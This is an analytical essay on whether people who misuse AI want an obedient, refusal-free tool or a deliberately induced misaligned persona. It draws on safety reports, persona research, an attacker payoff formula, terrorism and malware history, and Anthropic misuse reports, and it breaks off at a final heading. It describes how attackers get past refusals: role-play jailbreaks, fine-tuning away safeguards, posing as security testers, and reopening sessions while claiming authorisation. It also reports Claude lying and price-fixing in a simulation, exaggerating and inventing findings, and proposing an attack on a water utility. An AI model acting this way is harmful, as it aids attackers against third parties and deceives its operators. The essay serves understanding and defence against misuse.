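# Do people who misuse AI want an obedient tool or a misaligned character?

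## What an attacker can get from an AI model

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most of the concern is about large language models, which produce text, computer code and commands to other software by predicting what comes next in a sequence. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, so a person who wants to cause harm usually has to change the model's behaviour first. There are broadly two ways to do this. The person can remove the model's refusals but keep its obedience, which leaves a tool that follows any order, or get the model to play a character that pursues harmful aims of its own.

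Every case involves an attacker and an operator, who are sometimes the same person. The attacker is whoever wants the harm done, whether or not they run the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the model and gives it its instructions. A fraudster who runs a model on his own laptop is both, but if he tampers with a bank's customer assistant, he is only the attacker and the bank is the operator.

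### Safety training and the ways around it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers make a language model. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of responding to users. In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or reward outputs that people rate well and penalise those they rate badly. Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to make the model safer, partly by teaching it to refuse some requests.

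Developers usually aim for a model that is helpful, harmless and honest, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) in *Misalignment or misuse?*, a philosophical paper on whether well-behaved AI makes misuse easier. A helpful and honest model follows the user's instructions truthfully. A harmless one withholds dangerous output, even when the user wants it and it is true. These aims can conflict, and attacks often exploit the conflict. Only the harmlessness training hinders an attacker, who benefits from the rest. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even without harmlessness training.

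A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks give the model a role to play, and others are strings of near-gibberish found by automated search. Developers have made their models harder to jailbreak, but sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts, according to tests summarised in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

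A refusal-removed model is one that somebody has altered so that it no longer declines harmful requests. People often sell or share such models as "uncensored". Unlike a jailbreak, the change lasts from one conversation to the next. Anyone who can type to a model can try a jailbreak, but retraining a model requires either a fine-tuning service (further training that a developer offers to customers) or a copy of the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned. Some developers publish their weights, and heise online's news article *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the safeguards on these open-weight models are easier to remove. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite experiments in which a tiny amount of further fine-tuning overwrote the behaviour that safety training had put in.

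### Agents and personas

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. It might create files, send email, browse the web or hand tasks to other agents, and extra software around the model helps it plan. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, found that agents had become more capable and reliable but still made basic errors. Agents matter for misuse because an attacker no longer has to carry out a chatbot's suggestions by hand.

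A persona is the character a model enacts, with recognisable traits, manner and aims. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a text predictor comes to have one:

- The model's basic task is to continue a text plausibly. A chat product puts a hidden preamble in front of the conversation, which describes a helpful assistant and often gives some sample dialogue.
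- The most plausible continuation is whatever an assistant of that description would write, so the model in effect plays the assistant.
- Each new line of the conversation adds to the description, and enough new lines can overwrite it. A user can therefore steer the model into a quite different part, on purpose or by accident.
- The available parts come from the training text, which is full of novels, screenplays and biographies. The rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself is a stock figure of science fiction, so the model can play that too.

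Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser more than to an actor with a script. It keeps a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than a single character fixed at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

They wrote mainly about base models and left open how far the account still holds after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it largely does. On their view, a model learns a repertoire of characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to talk about this character's beliefs and goals, as a reader might with a character in a novel, but much riskier to attribute beliefs and goals to the underlying model. Words like "loyal" and "treacherous" are likewise safest when applied to the character. Marks and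 colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether the model has some source of goal-directed behaviour that belongs to no persona.

An induced misaligned persona is a character with harmful aims of its own that someone deliberately brings out in a model through a prompt, training, or the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Such characters can also appear unintentionally. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after a developer trains a model on narrow bad examples. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) traced it to an internal pattern that is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters.

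A model may not play a villain well. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play characters ranging from moral paragons to pure villains, and the portrayals became steadily less convincing as the characters became less moral. The models had the most trouble with deceit and manipulation, and tended to substitute crude aggression. Models with heavy safety training did particularly badly. The study tested acting, though, and a model that plays a villain unconvincingly could still do a good deal of damage if it had access to someone's email.

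### Willingness, loyalty, autonomy, and who is in charge

A model can be an obedient tool and a nasty character at the same time. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a malicious person who prompts a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dishonest dealer well, the model has to lie to each buyer about what that buyer doesn't know. The dealer is a nasty character, but every lie it tells serves the person who wrote the prompt.

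So the contrast has to be about something other than whether the model is playing a part. There seem to be four separate matters mixed up in it:

1. Willingness to harm third parties, meaning people other than the operator.
2. Loyalty to the operator.
3. Autonomy, or how many steps the model takes without anyone's approval.
4. Whether the attacker is the operator. This is a fact about the situation and not about the model.

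Four invented cases show how these come apart.

A fraudster asks a model with its refusals removed for an email that could pass for a bank's. He reads the draft, changes a line and sends it himself.

Suppose a thief tells an AI agent to copy a firm's customer database and touch nothing else. The agent works through several hundred steps overnight while the thief sleeps. By morning, the thief has the database and the firm's systems are otherwise unchanged.

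Another thief wants the same database but gives the agent the persona of a criminal mastermind who despises everyone. The agent gets the data, then refuses to hand it over and threatens to expose the thief unless he pays.

A former supplier with a grudge slips a description of a spiteful character into documents that a company's assistant reads and remembers. From then on, the assistant misleads the company's staff and insults its customers.

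| Case | Willing to harm third parties | Loyal to its operator | Steps without approval | Attacker is the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing writer | Yes | Yes | One | Yes |
| Overnight intrusion agent | Yes | Yes | Hundreds | Yes |
| Mastermind that turns on its user | Yes | No | Hundreds | Yes |
| Villain in a company's assistant | Yes | No | Depends on the company's set-up | No |

The phishing writer and the overnight agent differ only in autonomy. An autonomous agent can be fully obedient, although people often use "autonomous" to suggest that a system is out of control. The overnight agent does exactly what the thief wanted. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation that comes close to this kind of obedience. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. It cheated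 outsiders in pursuit of the goal it had been given, but it is less clear whether a real owner would have wanted illegal price-fixing.

That doubt is a reason to describe results separately from character. Fidelity is the probability that an agent does what the attacker intended. An off-target action is anything harmful or costly the agent does that the attacker did not intend. Disloyalty lowers fidelity, but so do mistakes. A perfectly loyal agent may misread a file name and delete the wrong database.

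The overnight agent and the mastermind are both willing to break into the firm, but they differ in loyalty. Some experiments support treating willingness and loyalty as separate properties. Training a model to write insecure code that nobody asked for can make it misbehave broadly, but Marks and colleagues report that the effect goes away when the same training examples include an explicit request for insecure code. They explain that doing harmful work on request suggests the writer follows instructions, while doing it unasked suggests malice. Similarly, when OpenAI worked with a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful queries, a misaligned character appeared only after they trained the model on bad answers. The character was stronger than in the version with refusal training, so removing refusals may make a misaligned character easier to produce, and the two properties may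 not be completely independent in practice.

An assistant can also be unwilling to harm third parties without being disloyal to its operator. An ordinary assistant, for example, declines to write a phishing email for its operator but still helps him with his tax return. An assistant that reports him to the police is both unwilling and disloyal.

The company's assistant involves the last of the four. The operator is the victim here, so the attacker wants the model to be disloyal to the operator. The word "misaligned" is unclear here because it doesn't specify whom the model is misaligned with. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as a match between the system's goals and those of a particular group, such as its designers, its users or everyone. By this definition, a refusal-removed model used by a fraudster is well aligned with the fraudster but badly misaligned with the public,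 while the mastermind is misaligned with both.

An attacker who compromises someone else's agent can also choose to plant either a command or a character. A command is a specific instruction, such as to forward every invoice to an outside address. The agent obeys the attacker on that one point and otherwise behaves as before. A character is a persona with no specific instruction attached, so the attacker has to accept whatever it goes on to do.

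A misaligned character may happen to want what the attacker wants. For example, an activist who hates an oil company might induce a character that hates it too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system statically aligned with someone if their goals agree at the moment, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep agreeing when that person's goals change. Loyalty here requires dynamic alignment, but the activist's character is aligned only statically. If the activist settles with the company and calls off the campaign, an obedient agent would stop, but the character would carry on.

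### Why it matters which one an attacker wants

Research on AI risk usually files these dangers under different headings. Bengio and colleagues put malicious use in one part of their report and loss of control in another, among the malfunctions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, draws a similar line. In misuse the user supplies the harmful objective, and the system need not depart from the user's intention at all. The paper writes the user's capability with AI assistance as

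$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where $C_{\text{user}}$ is what the user could do unaided, $C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of the AI, and $X$ is whatever outside access is available, to tools or information for instance. The formula is only schematic, and it allows for the possibility that the assistance doesn't help. It has no separate term for what the AI is trying to do, which is reasonable if the AI is trying to do what the user says. The same paper allows that misuse and misalignment can occur together, and a deliberately induced villain is such a case: a person means harm, and the system acts on aims that the person does not control.

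Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model playing a villain has real effects once it can send email or get into a bank account. Someone who has sent money to a swindler is not comforted to learn that the swindler was a role. In their view, it hardly matters at that point whether the model is acting for itself or only playing a character who does so. If they are right, deliberately inducing a villain could be a form of misuse in its own right. Some safeguards could handle it badly, since a filter that looks for harmful requests may let through a request that only describes a personality.

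How much this matters depends on who would want to do it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that operators cannot use a system to carry out a plan if they cannot get it to act reliably on their goals, which is a reason to think few people would. Their argument is about hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all cognitive work, though they suggest that the same tension may exist in a milder form today. They also note that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act even if it would not support a long plan. The argument applies most clearly to an attacker who runs the model and wants a definite result, and less to one who would accept almost any harm or whose intended victim is the operator.

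## When disobedience costs the attacker

An attacker who hands a job to an AI agent has the same problem as anyone who delegates. The subordinate may want something different, and the person in charge often can't watch closely enough to find out. Economists call this the principal-agent problem and have mostly applied it to people, such as employers who can't see how hard their employees work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a plan needs a reliable system, and a formula for the attacker's gains and losses makes that point more precise.

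### A payoff formula

Suppose an attacker could use either an obedient tool or an induced misaligned persona for the same job. Six quantities matter:

- $p$ is the probability that the agent gets to act. It falls if the model refuses, if the agent can't reach the target, or if a defender stops it first.
- $q$ is the agent's fidelity, given that it acts.
- $V$ is what the intended harm is worth to the attacker.
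- $W$ is what the agent's other behaviour is worth to the attacker, on average, when it does something else.
- $L$ is what off-target actions cost the attacker, for example in lost money, exposure or retaliation.
- $c$ is the running cost, which the attacker pays whatever happens.

With probability $p$ the agent acts. It then delivers $V$ with probability $q$, or else delivers $W$ at a cost of $L$. The expected payoff is

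$$E = p\,[\,qV + (1-q)(W-L)\,] - c$$

All the values are on the attacker's own scale, so the victim's suffering counts only as far as the attacker cares about it.

To compare the two options, assume for now that $p$ and $c$ are the same for both. Subtract the character's payoff from the tool's, and the running costs cancel:

$$E_{\text{tool}} - E_{\text{character}} = p\,[\,(q_{\text{tool}} - q_{\text{character}})V - (q_{\text{tool}} - q_{\text{character}})(W-L)\,]$$

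$$= p\,(q_{\text{tool}} - q_{\text{character}})(V - W + L)$$

If the tool has the higher fidelity, the sign depends only on the last bracket, and the tool is better whenever $V + L$ is greater than $W$. Disobedience would appeal to the attacker only if they valued the agent's other behaviour more than the intended harm, by a margin larger than the loss from off-target actions.

Two hypothetical attackers show how much this can matter. For both, let $p = 0.5$ and $c = 5$, with a fidelity of 0.9 for the tool and 0.4 for the character. These numbers are illustrative, and experiments are needed to measure how unreliable such characters are.

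An extortionist wants to lock a company's files and sell it the key. The plan is worth 100 to him if it works. Nothing else the agent might do earns him any money, so $W = 0$. Off-target actions cost him 50, since a careless agent might destroy the files he is holding for ransom or expose him.

- Tool: $0.5 \times [0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (0 - 50)] - 5 = 37.5$
- Character: $0.5 \times [0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times (0 - 50)] - 5 = 0$

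He breaks even at a fidelity of exactly 0.4, and below that he would do better to give up the scheme.

An indiscriminate saboteur wants to harm the company and doesn't mind how. She values any damage at 100, whether or not she planned it, and expects surprises to do her no harm.

- Tool: $0.5 \times [0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 100] - 5 = 45$
- Character: $0.5 \times [0.4 \times 100 + 0.6 \times 100] - 5 = 45$

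| Attacker | $V$ | $W$ | $L$ | Payoff from the tool | Payoff from the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist | 100 | 0 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Indiscriminate saboteur | 100 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

For a saboteur who would welcome any destruction, the formula scores the obedient tool and the misaligned character equally, but small changes in the assumptions put the tool ahead. If she assigns even a small loss to surprises, say $L = 10$ because the character might name her, the tool leads by 2.5. $W$ is also an average over everything the agent does instead of following the plan, including things that hurt nobody and so are worth nothing to her. If a character spends half its off-plan time boasting, $W$ is 50 rather than 100, and the tool leads 42.5 to 30 even with $L = 0$.

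For an attacker to prefer the character, it has to bring some advantage that the tool lacks. There seem to be five candidates:

- Better access, which means a higher $p$. If the saboteur's character gets to act 60% of the time instead of 50%, it is worth 55 to her. One way to get better access might be to plant the character in an agent that someone else operates.
- Persistence. A character with aims of its own might carry on after the attacker has lost contact or gone to prison, and so get more chances to do harm.
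- Lower cost. An agent that needs no instructions takes less of the attacker's time, which lowers $c$.
- Deniability. If investigators blame a malfunction, the attacker escapes some of the consequences, and $L$ falls.
- A value in unpredictability itself. If the saboteur valued surprises at 120 and the planned damage at 100, the character would be worth 51 to her and the tool 46.

None of the middle three, nor better access, would be enough alone to make the extortionist prefer the misaligned character. Guaranteed access would raise the character's value to him from 0 to 5, as would eliminating running costs. Removing the penalty for off-target actions would raise it to 15. He would need all three changes together to reach 40, slightly more than the 37.5 he gets from an ordinary tool.

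### Terrorist leaders and their operatives

Terrorist groups make a useful test because their subordinates have aims of their own, as a villainous character does. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues in *Bureaucracy and Control in Terrorist Organizations* (2008) that excessive or misdirected violence can damage a group's cause as badly as too little. So $L$ in the formula can be large even for people who are trying to kill.

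Shapiro gives several reasons why operatives and leaders disagree. People who are good at violence tend to want more of it than is politically useful, a complaint Lenin made about his own recruits. Operatives in hiding also know less about the political effects of their attacks, and isolated cells can come to value action for its own sake. In 2005 the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq told a cell in Ramadi to take more care over whom it killed, because local people would otherwise start fighting the group. Operatives can also steal. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Underfunding in Terrorist Organizations*, model middlemen who skim money because leaders cannot monitor them without risking exposure.

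Shapiro's own model starts with a leader who knows the politically best target, $\theta$, and an operative who doesn't. The operative would rather attack $\theta - d$, where $d$ measures how far the two disagree. The leader can send messages about the target, but each one makes the government more likely to identify him and stop the attack. Control therefore raises $q$ and lowers $p$. A leader who valued all targets equally would have no reason to accept that trade. The model predicts that leaders will exert more control the more their political goals require them to discriminate between targets.

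He tested this on 109 documents that coalition forces captured near Sinjar, on Iraq's border with Syria, in October 2007. They came from the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. By many accounts, relations with local people had begun to sour in the summer of 2006, so indiscriminate violence and theft were doing the group more harm. Its paperwork became more detailed over the same period. A report covering late October to late December 2006 put spending into broad categories. A report from early 2007 covered only 15 days and listed each payment with its recipient and purpose. The group also kept registers of its fighters' names, arrival dates and duties. Any of these records could have led its enemies to its members.

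This is what the formula predicts when $L$ rises, but Shapiro points out that the documents are not a random sample. He also suggests that the group may have kept careful accounts partly to show a sceptical public that it was honest, rather than to control its members.

The same pattern appears outside Iraq. In *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, Shapiro and Siegel (2012) reviewed 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups from the 1880s onwards. They found serious conflicts of this kind between leaders and members in 57, and monitoring that put the group's security at risk in 25. They think the second figure is an undercount, because paperwork is dull to read about and memoirs tend to leave it out. The Basque group ETA was especially stubborn about keeping records. French police seized a large cache of its documents in 1986 and used them for a series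 of damaging raids. When they caught one of its top leaders the next year, he was carrying a chart of the organisation.

Al-Qaeda's attack of 11 September 2001 seems to be a counterexample, because it was both large and closely planned. Shapiro's book *The terrorist's dilemma*, which examines the conflict between control and secrecy, treats the attack as an exception, according to a *Book Review* from Social Science Space (2015). Al-Qaeda then had a degree of security in Afghanistan that terrorist groups no longer have. That security may have let it control its people without giving up as much secrecy as other groups must.

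All this is evidence that leaders will make sacrifices for fidelity. It is weaker evidence about how they would choose between an obedient subordinate and a disobedient one, because they had no fully obedient operatives available. They put up with unruly people because they had few others to choose from. An attacker with a model whose refusals have been removed may have an option these leaders lacked, and so even less reason to tolerate disobedience.

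### From worms to botnets

Malicious software, or malware, has no aims, so it can only show what happens when an attacker can't control what he has released. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without further instructions. According to Shmatikov's lecture slides *Malware*, an early example, the Morris worm of 1988, carried no malicious payload, but it multiplied without control, slowed the machines it infected, and reached about a tenth of all computers then on the internet. The disruption appears to have been an accident. A program that doesn't do what its author intended can cause enormous damage without giving him anything he wanted.

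A botnet is a network of infected computers that take orders from whoever controls it. *Botnets*, a set of lecture slides from UC Santa Barbara, dates the big worms Code Red, Blaster and Sasser to between 2001 and 2005. Bots had begun separately in the early 1990s, as programs that managed chat channels while the human operator was away. Criminals later turned them into a trade. Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's site, describes how a newcomer with no programming skills could enter it by buying a ready-made bot on a forum, paying someone to disguise its code from antivirus tools, or stealing an existing botnet. University of Chicago lecture slides on the criminal economy list botnets alongside spam, extortion and services that charge for each computer they infect.

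A botnet is worth buying or renting because it follows commands. A customer may want to send spam today and knock a website offline tomorrow, so a worm he can't control is useless to him, however many computers it infects.

People who wrote worms out of curiosity or spite may have given way to others who wanted an income, so the move to botnets doesn't show that vandals learned to prefer control. This fits the formula, since someone who wants a specific result loses more from low fidelity than someone who enjoys any disruption. Botnet owners sold control but still kept a good deal of autonomy in their malware. Securelist notes that a bot may copy itself just as a worm does, which helps the attacker reach more machines. He can then direct them through the command channel.

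### Why an extortionist has to be believed

Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. A victim who pays has to trust the attacker to hand over the key, and can't go to court if the attacker doesn't. Each time an attacker breaks that promise, future victims have more reason not to pay.

This seems to have happened with WannaCry, which spread through hospitals, schools, businesses and homes in more than 150 countries in May 2017. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the malware infected about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 from each victim. Victims who paid did not get their computers unlocked, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack to North Korea* (2017). Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, said that people stopped paying once word of this spread.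 The United States blamed North Korea for the attack and believed it had made little money from it.

This is one government's account of an adversary, and it doesn't establish that money was the main aim. But it suggests that the extortionist's $L$ should include both the loss on one failed job and the payments that later victims refuse to make. A character that enjoyed cruelty could cause the same loss by deleting the files after the victim pays or by demanding more money.

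None of this matters to an attacker who is only pretending to be an extortionist. In June 2017 another attack, NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand on computers whose data it was destroying. Help Net Security's *UK government officially blames Russia for NotPetya attack* quotes Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which noted that the demand gave victims no identification number, so the attackers could not have known whose data to unlock. Broken payment systems reduced WannaCry's takings, but NotPetya's attackers weren't trying to make money.

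### NotPetya and the price of losing control

NotPetya comes closest to the saboteur in the worked example. Western governments attribute it to Russian military intelligence, the GRU. According to Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the hackers broke into the update server of a popular Ukrainian accounting program and hid their malware in an update. The malware then copied itself across each customer's network before destroying the data. Maschmeyer gives an estimate of 500,000 disabled computers in Ukraine and puts the damage at roughly half a percent of the country's 2017 GDP.

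Britain's Foreign Office said that the attack mainly targeted Ukrainian finance, energy and government, but that its "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread to businesses elsewhere in Europe and in Russia. DW named the drug company Merck, the shipping firm Maersk and the delivery company TNT among the victims. Rosneft, Russia's state-owned oil company, was also hit.

According to Maschmeyer, the spread hurt Russia in ways it did not foresee, including through American sanctions and the later indictment of six GRU officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) reports that the group's attacks caused nearly $1 billion in losses to three victims alone. The officers were in Russia, so the indictment may not have troubled them much personally. Still, $L$ was above zero even for an attacker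 who wanted destruction.

It is harder to tell whether the attackers misjudged the malware or just didn't care. Maschmeyer cites a conclusion from forensic work that they underestimated how far it would spread. The Foreign Office called the release reckless, which could be true in either case.

In October 2017 the same group released a related piece of malware, BadRabbit. This time a victim had to click on a fake software update, and the encryption was reversible. BadRabbit took about a year to develop, compared with six months for NotPetya, and affected only around 200 targets. Maschmeyer treats it as a more controlled successor, and a security firm he cites thought the attackers were trying to improve on earlier mistakes. But work on BadRabbit began around September 2016, well before NotPetya struck, which makes it less clear that the attackers were learning from NotPetya. About 65% of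 BadRabbit's victims were also in Russia, which is odd if the attackers had better control.

Maschmeyer claims more broadly that cyber operations have to trade speed, intensity and control against one another. NotPetya was quick and severe but uncontrolled, while BadRabbit was more controlled but slow and had no measurable strategic effect. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts the trade-off and thinks it also applies to hacking for profit. He objects to the conclusion that such operations are of little use, arguing that the attacks that achieved most, including NotPetya, reached many victims at once. In his 2022 reply, Maschmeyer held that the constraints limit attackers more as their goals become more important and urgent.

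Healey's point exposes a weakness in the formula, which treats $V$ as fixed whatever the fidelity. Suppose keeping a weapon under control cuts both $V$ and $W$ from 100 to 20, while the attacker loses 50 from off-target damage. With the same $p$, $c$ and fidelities as before, the controlled weapon is worth 2.5 and the uncontrolled one 30, so an attacker could rationally choose the uncontrolled one.

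But this is an argument for scale, not disobedience. NotPetya's creators could not have steered it across hundreds of thousands of machines even if they had wanted to. An obedient AI agent ordered to damage as many systems as possible is doing what its operator intended, however wide the damage. To prefer a villainous character, the saboteur would need some reason to think it could damage more systems than an obedient agent with the same orders. Healey and Maschmeyer also discuss whether AI might ease the trade-off by giving attackers better control of large operations. Maschmeyer expects defenders to gain as much from AI as attackers do, but Healey doubts that most defenders could afford it.

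### Where the formula is too simple

The formula covers a single job, and most attackers want to do more than one. If the first off-target action ends the campaign, perhaps because it exposes the attacker, the expected number of successes before then is $q/(1-q)$. This is nine for a tool with a fidelity of 0.9 and two-thirds for a character with a fidelity of 0.4. The gap between them is therefore much wider over repeated jobs than on a single one.

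Repetition also lets an attacker learn, though slowly, because bad luck can look like disobedience. Shapiro and Siegel give the example of Ahmed Ressam, who was on his way to bomb Los Angeles airport in 1999 when American border agents stopped him because he was nervous and sweating heavily. He had caught malaria in Afghanistan. If he had disappeared, his leaders would have found it hard to tell whether he had lost his nerve or fallen ill. Shapiro and Siegel think terrorist groups keep such dangerous records partly for this reason, since leaders need to remember how each operative has behaved over several operations. The operator of an AI agent may be able to read a log of everything it did, which should make learning quicker, but the log is also evidence against him.

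Their model also has a result that seems to conflict with this one. Leaders with a small pool of operatives will sometimes use one they know to be worse, because this helps motivate the better ones. That probably doesn't apply to software, because an attacker can run another copy of a reliable model and doesn't need to motivate it.

Finally, the formula shows which choice has the higher expected payoff, but attackers may misjudge it. Suppose the extortionist believes that his character has a fidelity of 0.95, perhaps because it played along in a few trial conversations. He chooses the character because he expects a payoff of 41.25, compared with 37.5 from the tool. But its real fidelity is 0.4, so on average he gets nothing. Some attackers may well induce misaligned personas through this kind of mistake, and the off-target actions would harm their victims just as much as if the choice had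 been sensible.

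## What criminals and spies ask of AI models

The payoff formula suggests that most attackers, because they need a particular result, should look for a model that complies, give it the work it does reliably, and keep control of the decisions where a mistake would be serious. There are now enough records of real misuse to check this. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and security firms watch the forums where criminals trade tools.

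### What 832 banned accounts did

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The study included only bans with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which yielded 13,873 observations.

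Most of the 832 attackers wanted help with preparation. A total of 574 (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, including malware in 560 cases. About 65% used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to weaken a target's defences. Far fewer used it to make decisions inside a network they had already broken into. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network.

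Writing malware on request takes little more autonomy from a model than writing a phishing email. But 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands as well as write them. So most of these attackers had an agent and still used it mainly for preparation.

That may be changing. Guru and colleagues gave each attacker a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but the requests changed too. Searches for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while capability development fell by 12%. The scores measure how worrying an account's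 activity was, not whether any attack succeeded.

A catalogue of techniques can't show what sort of agent an attacker wanted. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack by itself, and it presumably wouldn't record a request for a villainous character either. The attacker with the highest possible risk score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers did. This attacker stood out for linking the techniques together so that Claude could carry them out.

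### An espionage campaign with approval points

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for what it believes is a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. They got past the model's refusals partly by claiming to be security staff testing defences.

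Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets, and Claude had to stop for a person to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorise the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and decide what data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

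The reviews were necessary because Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Claude was unreliable even though nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it had aims of its own or was working against the operators.

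It is easy to add this checking to the payoff formula. Suppose a reviewer catches a proportion $r$ of off-target actions before they cost the attacker anything, and the review itself costs $k$. If the agent's other behaviour is worth nothing to the attacker, so that $W = 0$, the review is worth doing when

$$p\,(1-q)\,rL > k$$

For the extortionist in the earlier example, $p$ was 0.5 and $L$ was 50. If his reviewer catches 80% of off-target actions, review saves him 2 with the obedient tool and 12 with the misaligned character. So the character needs much closer supervision, which uses up some of the time an autonomous agent is supposed to save. Even if review cost nothing, the character would be worth only 12 to him, compared with 37.5 for the unreviewed tool. If the character hid its actions, review would also catch fewer of the off-target ones, which would lower $r$.

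### What attackers delegated in 2026

By 2026 some attackers had handed much more of their work to AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was an espionage operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a particular focus on military drones. The attackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system.

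AI agents did much of the routine work. They set up the websites behind phishing emails, sent the emails, and watched for people who fell for them. Under the attackers' direction, they also ran commands on victims' computers and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. In the phishing operation, the human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. But according to Anthropic, a person still made each decision about whom to target.

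Scheduled jobs renewed GTG-20006's stolen access and collected more of its victims' files with nobody present. So the group got at least some persistence, one of the possible advantages of a misaligned character, from obedient agents and scheduling.

Supervision was looser in the cases that Anthropic groups as GTG-50014. The attackers were criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and ran software that searched them for passwords and keys their developers had left in. Another broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. This attacker also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.

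The operators often gave Claude only a general goal, such as collecting data from a broad set of targets, and let it work out the details. Anthropic thinks many of them didn't fully understand the systems they were breaking into. Such operators can see whether an agent has obtained data they can sell, but can't easily judge whether its methods were sensible. At one technology company, the criminals took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, then put it on a public website to pressure the company into paying.

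The difference between these two cases fits Shapiro's prediction that leaders exert more control when the choice of target matters. A spy who wants drone designs has little use for a hotel chain's payroll, whereas an extortionist can make money from almost any company with sensitive data. But even an extortionist who doesn't care which company he robs needs the stolen data to be genuine and in his own possession.

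Anthropic concludes from its cases that "humans have retained the decisions that matter most to them". It names choosing targets, making money from the results, and reviewing them. For the GTG-50014 criminals, choosing a target may have meant little more than picking from what an automated search found. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

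An agent can also show initiative without having aims of its own. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker who was using Claude to scout for targets in early 2026. Without being asked, Claude found the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, recognised that it was critical infrastructure, and recommended attacking it. The attacker, who had no background in industrial control systems, followed the recommendation, but the attack failed. Claude's initiative served the attacker's purpose and left the decision to him. ThreatDown sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming examples.

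Attackers have given AI even longer stretches of work. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin*, a Finnish news article on research by the security firm Check Point, mentions the ransomware campaign JADEPUFFER. A person started it, and the AI then ran the extortion operation from beginning to end. In another case, an affiliate of a ransomware group used Claude Code against at least six organisations. When the model refused a task, the attacker opened a new session and claimed to have authorisation. He left the model to carry out stages of the attack by itself only after it complied.

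### What criminals discuss and sell

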